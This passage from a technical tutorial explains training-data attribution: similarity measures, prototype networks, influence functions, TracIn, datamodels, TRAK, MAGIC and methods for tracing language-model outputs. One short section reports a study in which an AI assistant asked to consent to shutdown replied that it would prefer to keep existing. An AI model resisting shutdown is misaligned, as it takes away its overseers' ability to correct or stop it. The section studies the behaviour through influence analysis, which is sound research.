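| Cosine of gradients | passed | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Distance between raw inputs fails the randomisation test because it never uses the network. Dot products do badly because a long vector can score higher than a more similar one. For an input with the vector (1, 0), an identical training example has a dot product of 1, but an example with the vector (2, 10) has a dot product of 2, although its cosine similarity is only 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the dot product of gradients and the influence function repeatedly selected the same few examples with very large gradients, whatever the class of the input. Representer points also rely on a dot product in the last hidden layer, so they may have a similar weakness, although their weights change the ranking.

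Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. Its near-perfect score on the same-class test is less impressive than it looks. For a model with a single layer, they show that

$$\cos(\nabla_\theta \ell, \nabla_\theta \ell') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

where $r$ lists the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes, suppose the network gives an input probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and so predicts the first class. Then $r$ = (−0.2, 0.2). A training example with probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) has $r'$ = (−0.4, 0.4) if its label is the first class and (0.6, −0.6) if its label is the second. The cosine is 1 in one case and −1 in the other. The measure has the labels built in, whereas hidden-layer distance does not. Labels can't account for the subclass result, however, because the cosine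 of $r$ alone scored at about chance level there.

Hanawa and colleagues treat the two class tests as tests of plausibility. If a network represents a certain cat much like a dog, a faithful list of neighbours should include the dog, and the list would then fail the tests. The tests are also a poor measure of whether an example influenced a prediction. Influence functions, which aim to find examples that change a prediction, score badly because such examples need not resemble the input. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses a Fisher kernel to find the training examples most responsible for a set of predictions, and this kernel passed the same-class test only 23% of the time.

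### Which part of the similar example

A similar image may contain several objects, and a person can't tell which of them matters. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine similar examples with heatmaps. They compute the cosine of gradients $S$ between a test image and a training image, then take the slope of $S$ with respect to each pixel of the training image:

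$$\nabla_{x_{\text{train}}}\, S(x_{\text{train}}, x_{\text{test}})$$

The heatmap is drawn on the training image but depends on the test image. In one example, a training photograph showed a person and a dog, and the heatmap highlighted whichever of the two appeared in the test image.

Bacha and George motivate the method with a linear model that learns $y = x_1 + x_2$. Every training example has $x_2 = 0$ except (0, 2). With a penalty of 1 on the squared weights, the model outputs 2.4 on the input (0, 3), where the correct answer is 3. The whole 2.4 comes from the second feature of that one example, so it is clear which example and which feature are responsible. In a deep network, the heatmap is a gradient smoothed with SmoothGrad, so it shows how small changes to the training image would alter the similarity. The cosine of gradients is measured at the end of training, so it indicates how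 a small further step on the training image would affect the prediction for the test image, not what the training image contributed during training.

### Networks with prototypes built in

All these methods add examples to a network that was trained without them. ProtoPNet, a bird classifier introduced by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, instead computes its predictions from comparisons with prototypes. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. The network has ten prototypes per species, each a vector of the same length, and scores each prototype $p$ by its closest match in the grid:

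$$\max_{z \in \text{grid}} \log\frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The score is large when some patch nearly equals the prototype and close to 0 when none is near. Each species' class score is a weighted sum of these scores. During training, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can view it. For one clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.95 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.45.

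*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two properties but not the third, because the network measures likeness by the distance between hidden vectors, while a person judges it from the pictures.

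Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the similarity ProtoPNet computes can differ from the similarity people see. Specially designed noise or traces of JPEG compression could lead it to incoherent matches. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, found problems on ordinary photographs too. One prototype for the rusty blackbird showed the neck, but in the closest test images the area of highest similarity varied between the eyes, the beak and the neck. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed the neck, and two for another species showed background. In their user study, people did not find many of the prototypes useful.

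Part of the problem is how ProtoPNet displays similarity. It enlarges a coarse 7-by-7 map to mark a patch of the photograph, but the hidden vector behind that patch depends on a much larger area. The similarity score is part of the network's computation, but the box that shows people what is similar is drawn from a post-hoc heatmap, which needs testing like any other.

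## Influence: how a training example changes a prediction

The training email most similar to the bank's letter need not be the reason why the spam filter blocked it. A direct test is to delete an email from the training data, retrain the filter on the rest and run it on the letter again. The resulting change is the leave-one-out effect. Write $z$ for a training example, $\hat\theta$ for the parameters after training on all $n$ examples, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the loss at a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ is

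$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$$

If removing a training example $z$ and retraining the network lowers its loss on a test example, $z$ was harmful to that prediction. Measuring this effect for each of 50,000 training examples would take 50,000 more training runs. An influence function estimates the effects from a single trained network. The idea comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel used it in 1974 to study how far one observation can move an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to image classifiers and other modern machine learning models.

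### Deriving the formula

Instead of deleting $z$, give it a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)$$

Since $L$ is an average over $n$ examples, setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the share of $z$ and so amounts to deleting it. At the minimum the slope is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

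Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. The first term changes at a rate given by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, times the rate at which the parameters move. The second term adds the gradient of the loss on $z$:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

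Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the predicted shift in the parameters when $z$ goes. By the chain rule, multiplying that shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the predicted leave-one-out effect:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta), \qquad \Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

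Without $H^{-1}$ this would be the dot product of gradients, one of the similarity measures that Hanawa and colleagues tested. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much moving the parameters would raise the loss on the other training examples. In directions where the curvature is 0.01, a gradient of a given size moves the parameters 100 times as far as in directions where it is 1, because the move raises that loss so little. Koh and Liang show the difference in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 counts as helpful for recognising a 7, since pixel values are never negative, but with it many of those images count as harmful.

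### Five numbers

The simplest case has a single parameter $\theta$ that estimates a set of numbers, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ for each number $x$. The total loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, which is 4 for the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

The curvature is 1, and the slope of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 will change the mean by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean actually drops to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature from all five numbers. Only four fifths of that curvature remains without the 10, and −1.2 divided by 0.8 is −1.5.

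The effect on a test loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - x_{\text{test}})^2$ depends on where the test point lies:

| Test point | Loss with the 10 | Loss without it | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.125 | −4.875 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −1.2 |

At test point 3, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.2, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and can't be negative. The formula extends the loss's slope at a mean of 4 in a straight line, but the actual loss falls to zero as the mean moves from 4 to 3, then rises as the mean moves on to 2.5.

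The close match at test point 0 is partly luck. The formula understates how far the mean moves, but it also ignores that the slope becomes gentler along the way, and the two errors nearly cancel.

Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With ten copies of each number, removing a single 10 changes the loss at test point 3 by −0.115, and the formula predicts −0.12.

### Working without the inverse Hessian

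A ResNet-50 image classifier has about 25 million parameters, so its Hessian has over 600 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating $s = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ using only products of the Hessian with vectors, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They compute $s$ once per test example and take its dot product with the loss gradient of each training example.

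One way to find $s$ is conjugate gradients, a standard procedure that searches for the vector $t$ that minimises $\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$, where $v$ is the test gradient. Each step goes through the whole training set. A faster way starts from $h_0 = v$ and repeats

$$h_j = v + h_{j-1} - H_j h_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on one training example, drawn at random. With a single parameter, a constant curvature of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. The procedure needs a loss scaled so that the curvature is at most 1. On 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten repeats of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there were training examples.

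Later work often replaces the Hessian itself with a simpler matrix. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, which rules out negative curvature for the usual losses. K-FAC simplifies further by handling each layer separately and writing its curvature as a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each of these has a million entries, while the full matrix would have a trillion. K-FAC is one of three approximations that *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares on language models. The crudest approximation treats all directions as equally curved, which leaves only the similarity of gradients.

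### Koh and Liang's experiments

Koh and Liang tested influence predictions on a logistic regression model, which has no hidden layers, by removing each of the 500 training digits with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified test digit. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They repeated the test with the 100 most influential digits on a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes. To save time, they continued training this network from its trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining it from scratch.

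The formula needs second derivatives, which a ReLU lacks at its corner. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a linear classifier whose loss has a similar corner, and it greatly overestimated the effects. When they replaced the corner with a smooth curve for the calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects.

Their most practical test concerned hospital readmission. They took records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, of whom 24 were children, and removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and a model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But for a misclassified child, the four children in the training data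 were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

Influence can also help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and ranked each email by its estimated effect on its own loss. Checking emails in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

Another experiment compared two classifiers of dogs and fish that both labelled a test photograph of a fish correctly. In the classifier based on pixel distance, similar-looking fish mostly helped and similar-looking dogs mostly hurt. In an Inception network with only its last layer retrained, some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Koh and Liang also used the formula to find invisibly small changes to training images that would make a chosen prediction wrong. They targeted each of 591 correct predictions separately.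 Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped 57% of them, and altering ten flipped all but one. Koh and Liang had thus used the influence estimates to find real weaknesses, although influence is much easier to estimate when only the last layer is trained than for a whole network.

### Where networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the slope of the loss is zero, and that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training of a large network usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the network's loss is flat in many directions and curves downwards in some. The inverse Hessian doesn't exist if the curvature is zero in any direction, and the formula moves the parameters the wrong way along directions where the curvature is negative.

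The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This can change the result a lot. A gradient of 1 in a direction with curvature 0.001 gives a shift of 1,000 without damping and 9.9 with $\lambda = 0.1$. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and that choice helps define what the score measures, as the closeness setting does in LIME.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the estimates on a range of networks. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the estimates and the effects of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Since approximating the inverse Hessian made only a marginal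 difference here, most of the error must have come from the formula itself.

On larger image datasets they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most predicted influence on it. The rank correlations were:

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
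| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates get worse in deeper networks. Weight decay improves them in some cases and worsens them in others. For the small network that Koh and Liang used, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and it was lower for training images with only moderate influence.

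On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The retraining they used as the standard was itself unreliable at this scale. When they trained the network for two more passes on all the data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by nearly as much.

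Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, remarked that the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

### An answer to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- *Warm start.* The formula describes a move away from the trained parameters, whereas retraining from scratch can end somewhere else entirely. If only the sum of two parameters matters, (1, 3) and (2, 2) fit equally well, and the starting point determines which of them training finds.
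- *Proximity.* Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
- *Non-convergence.* Retraining also continues the training. Suppose training on the five numbers had stopped at 3.5. Retraining fully without the 10 gives 2.5, a change of −1, but finishing the original training would have changed the estimate by +0.5. The removal accounts for −1.5.
- *Linearisation.* The formula extends a slope in a straight line, which caused the error at test point 3.
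- *Solver error.* Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

In every network they tested, from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, the first three parts were larger than the last two. Those three are differences between questions, not mistakes in calculation. The question that the formula does answer, they argue, is how the trained network would change if one raised its loss on $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they are. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For trained parameters $\theta_s$ it is

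$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D\big(f_\theta(x^{(i)}), f_{\theta_s}(x^{(i)})\big) - \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$$

where $D$ measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. For squared error, $D$ is simply the training loss with the network's own predictions in place of the correct answers, so stopping early no longer matters.

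To test this, they removed 20 randomly chosen training images of digits, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation of the influence estimates with three versions of the truth:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
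| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Four of the five correlations in the first column are lower than any in Basu and colleagues' table. One reason may be that Basu and colleagues looked at the images with the most predicted influence, whereas a random image barely affects the network, so chance differences in training can outweigh its effect. The two groups also disagree about retraining from scratch, which in Basu and colleagues' check gave much the same results as continuing from the trained parameters.

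Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate after all, and that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. The argument is convincing for those purposes, because a person will inspect the examples anyway. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the bank's letter would have got through without a certain email in the training data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they fine-tuned four language models. Deleting or doubling the examples with extreme influence scores had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting the answers in those examples changed the models' behaviour more than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen ones.

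### Following the training steps

An influence function uses only the final parameters. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up effects over the course of training. An update with learning rate $\eta_t$ on a batch of $B$ examples moves the parameters by $-\tfrac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$ on account of $z$. To a first approximation, this lowers the test loss by $\tfrac{\eta_t}{B}$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn sums these amounts over copies of the network saved during training, called checkpoints:

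$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

A positive score means that $z$ helped. The method needs no Hessian and does not require training to have converged, but it ignores how later training changes the effect of an earlier step. In the five-number example, suppose that $\theta$ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and every batch contains all five numbers. While the estimate is below 3, the 10 pulls it upward, which lowers the loss at test point 3 and raises the 10's score. Above 3, the same pull raises the loss and lowers the score. Once the estimate has settled at 4, every further step lowers the score by another 0.12, although the pulls of the five numbers cancel out and the estimate no longer moves. The score therefore depends on how long training continues, while the leave-one-out effect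 stays at −0.375.

SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, does carry each effect forward. If $z$ is missing from the update at step $s$ only, the predicted change in the test loss at the end of training is

$$\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla \ell(z, \theta_s)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian on the batch at step $t$. The product in brackets tracks how later updates shrink or enlarge the shift. For the five numbers, leaving the 10 out of one step lowers the estimate by 0.12, and every later step multiplies that shift by 0.9. Leaving it out of every step gives 0.12 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.2, which is exactly the shift that the influence function predicts. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, find a more general link of this kind. Influence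 functions emerge as a limit of differentiating through the training steps, even if the loss isn't convex, that is, bowl-shaped.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues found that a large part of the error in such methods comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses them to scale each parameter's step. Because of the squares, leaving out an example no longer amounts to a simple shift in the parameters. The researchers derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with retraining that left one example out of a single update. For GPT-2, a small language model, the rank correlation with retraining rose from 0.48 with the original formula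 to 0.84 with the AdamW version, at a learning rate of 0.00001.

Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. On a small digit classifier, the corrected formula reached 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.21 at 0.001. The results suggest that such scores are more reliable for late training steps and small learning rates, and Deng and colleagues draw the same lesson for choosing training data. When they selected examples by predicted benefit, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and looking 25 steps ahead worked best at 0.0001. Their largest model had about a billion parameters. Also, leaving an example out of one update is a smaller change than leaving it out of training altogether.

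### Regression over retrained networks

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the calculus with an experiment. They work like ContextCite, with training examples in the place of sentences. One trains many networks on random subsets of the data, records each network's output on the test example, and fits a weighted sum in which $v_i$ is 1 if example $i$ was in the subset and 0 if not:

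$$f(v) \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are the attributions. Because each subset leaves out many examples, the method can detect redundancy, which the leave-one-out effect misses. Suppose the filter blocks the bank's letter if at least one of two near-identical emails is in the training data. Deleting either email alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. The filter behaves like the toy network "either", and a regression over subsets that include each email half the time gives each a weight of ½.

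The drawback is that a good fit can take thousands of training runs. Park and colleagues introduced TRAK in 2023 to make the same predictions with far fewer. It treats a trained network as linear in its parameters, compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, and applies an influence formula to the simplified model. It averages the results over several networks to reduce noise.

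The usual test for methods that estimate influence is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train networks on new random subsets of the training data. For each test example, they compute the rank correlation across subsets between the method's predicted outputs and the networks' actual outputs, then average the correlations over test examples. Because the score depends only on rank order, overstating every effect tenfold does not lower it.

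### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the influence function exactly. Give every training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. With the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, the whole of training becomes a function $f(w)$ from weights to the final output. An algorithm called REPLAY then works backwards through all the training steps to find the slope of the output with respect to every weight. The prediction for any other set of weights is

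$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla_w f(\mathbf{1}) \cdot (w - \mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for all weights equal to 1. Setting a weight to 0 deletes the example. There is no Hessian to invert and no need for convergence.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method, MAGIC, on a ResNet-9 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They deleted random sets of 1% of the training images, retrained the classifier, and compared the resulting losses with MAGIC's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96, while existing methods, including TRAK, reached only 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC because it differentiates through the same training run that the test repeats, with the same random choices, whereas earlier methods are designed to predict an average over runs.

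Even an exact slope gives only a straight-line approximation to the effect of removing data. For the five numbers, it gives the same −1.2 at test point 3 as the ordinary formula. The high scores show that the approximation is good when only 1% of the data is removed, but they don't show whether it would hold for half. Training must also be smooth, so that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the slope. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition, so Ilyas and Engstrom have to adjust them. If somebody has already trained a network with an unsuitable recipe, MAGIC explains a modified version of the network.

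According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), calculating the slopes for one test example takes about as much compute as training the network. The same slopes can then be used for every possible deletion. But each new test example needs a new calculation, so Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their study of many test sentences.

### Differences between training runs

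Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better method can reduce the first term. The second term is the variation between runs, which the training data cannot explain and which can easily hide a leave-one-out effect. If the loss on the letter varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 and deleting an email changes the average loss by 0.01, it takes about 7,200 runs with the email and 7,200 without it to reduce the standard error of the estimated change to half the effect.

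MAGIC removes the second term by fixing all the random choices. This suits the bank, which wants to know about the particular filter that blocked its letter. An engineer deciding which emails to leave out of the next filter's training data needs the average over training runs, and can estimate it by repeating MAGIC with different random choices.

*f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK vary considerably when only the order of the training data changes. An engineer who deletes low-scoring data based on one run may therefore remove examples that matter in the next. The paper proposes defining influence over the distribution of training runs.

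Mlodozeniec and colleagues also set out to explain the distribution of predictions across training runs, and point out that an example can change this distribution without changing its average. Suppose every run gives the letter a spam probability of 0.5 when a certain email is in the training data. Without that email, half the runs give 0.2 and the other half give 0.8. The average is still 0.5, so a method that predicts averages gives the email a score of zero, even though removing it makes the filter's verdict depend on the training run.

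All these methods assume that removing one training example leaves the others unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose behaviour affects the data they receive later. If a spam filter learns from the messages that users report, removing one early email from its training data changes which messages reach users, and so which ones they report. Deleting that email from a stored log and retraining on the rest misses this part of the email's effect.

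## Tracing a language model's output to its training text

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The training passages that state this fact may not be the ones that made the model give that answer. The fact may appear in a few encyclopaedia entries, while the model's tendency to write "Warsaw" comes mostly from thousands of news reports that mention the city. A passage that states the fact can have almost no effect if the model had already learned it from other passages. Any passage that states the fact can serve as a reference for the answer, but someone who wants to change the answer by changing the training data needs to find the passages that caused it.

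Influence functions are meant to find the training texts that caused a model's output. Researchers have to approximate these functions for language models because the Hessian is enormous, and so is the number of training texts to score against each query (the output being traced).

### Making influence affordable

K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian, is short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Let $a$ be the list of inputs to a layer and $s$ the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The gradient for the layer's weights is then the table of products $G = a s^\top$. K-FAC treats $a$ and $s$ as independent, so that the layer's curvature $F$ splits into two small matrices:

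$$F \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

The product $A \otimes S$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole matrix $S$. Applying the inverse curvature to a gradient $G$ means computing $A^{-1} G S^{-1}$, which requires inverting only the two small matrices.

A layer with a single weight shows how the independence assumption can make the curvature estimate wrong. Suppose $(a, s)$ is (1, 1) for half the texts and (3, 3) for the rest. Then $A$ and $S$ are both 5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 25, but the average of $(as)^2$ is 41. If the pairs are instead (1, 3) and (3, 1), K-FAC still gives 25, but the average is 9. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them, so it gives the correct 41 and 9. This takes another pass over the data. In the GPT-2-type models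 that Sindlinger and colleagues studied, the correction hardly mattered, since the two versions' rankings of training sentences had a correlation of at least 0.97.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work on influence had 300 million. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older step-by-step estimate of the inverse Hessian and far faster. They measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a small adjustment to the trained model, so the result doesn't show that the estimates predict the effects of retraining.

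Computing a gradient for every training text was still slow. To save time, Grosse and colleagues used each pass over the data for dozens of queries, and sometimes searched only texts that shared distinctive words with the query. The second shortcut discards any influential text that uses different words.

TrackStar, a method from Google DeepMind, computes each training text's gradient once, compresses it and stores it for all later queries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and to its entire training set of 365 million texts, about 160 billion tokens. For a training text $z$ and a query $q$, the score is

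$$\frac{g(z) \cdot g(q)}{\lVert g(z) \rVert\, \lVert g(q) \rVert}, \qquad g(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of each parameter's gradient, stops a few parameters from dominating the result. The random projection $P$ compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. The matrix $R$ replaces the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimate it from the compressed gradients of both training texts and queries. Including the queries gives less weight to whatever they all share, such as the wording of a question template.

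The score is a cosine, so texts with huge gradients don't rank high for every query, but very short texts have an advantage. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0). A long article that mentions the right city among much else has a gradient of (3, 4), and a three-word caption naming the city has a gradient of (1, 0). The dot product ranks the article first, by 3 to 1, but the cosine ranks the caption first, by 1 to 0.6. Sindlinger and colleagues, who also used cosines, saw this effect in their rankings for facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top ten texts had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23."

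### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues traced a conversation in which an AI assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared only short strings of words with the conversation. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a passage of fiction in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

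The influence scores are limited evidence that the assistant learned its reply from science fiction. They came from models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on general text, whereas the assistant had also been trained further, or fine-tuned. Grosse and colleagues also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and left out the parameters of the attention layers. The scores suggest which pretraining texts make such a reply more likely, but that only partly explains why this assistant gave it.

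They also found that influence was spread over many texts rather than concentrated in a handful, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a few passages. A text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt. A sentence that puts "Warsaw" before "the capital of Poland" may therefore have little influence on the response to a prompt that reverses them, even though it states the same fact.

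In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) compared factual questions with three simple kinds of mathematical problem. They ranked documents from a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens by influence, for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. A document tended to have a similar influence on all mathematical problems of the same kind, and the top documents often showed how to solve them with a formula or computer code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general procedure and were not looking up answers. Similar scores would also arise if the models had learned only the layout of such problems from these documents, so the conclusion also depends on what the top documents contain. For the factual questions, according to Sindlinger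 and colleagues, a document supporting the answer was among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

### Keyword search as a rival

BM25 is a standard keyword search method that scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. It does not use the language model. Chang and colleagues compared it with TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. For each fact, the methods ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, an average of 2.5 of which stated the fact.

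BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences TrackStar found had more effect on the answer. To measure this effect, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because its score, a product of two gradients, is itself an estimate of what one training step does. The test also measures what the finished model would learn from the sentence, which may differ from what it learned from the sentence during training.

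Many of the influential texts that did not state the fact contained a common name or entity, or gave other examples of the same relation. Such texts can make an answer more likely without containing it. For instance, a text about American colleges makes "USA" a better guess for any college. Influence aligned more closely with stating the fact as models grew and trained on more text.

Influence can beat keyword search when there are fewer texts to choose from. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports a test on Pythia-1B, a small open model, with 66 factual queries and only 5,473 candidate texts. Each method's score is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first text that expresses the fact, so a perfect score is 1. Plain cosine similarity of gradients scored 0.836, and BM25 keyword search scored 0.583.

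The number of sentences searched can by itself change the result drastically. TRAK, an older influence method, scored 0.401 on the same measure when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 distracting sentences per query, but 0.001 when they gave it all 19.6 million sentences. Results from a few thousand texts are therefore weak evidence of how well a method can search a whole pretraining corpus.

### A test with known evidence

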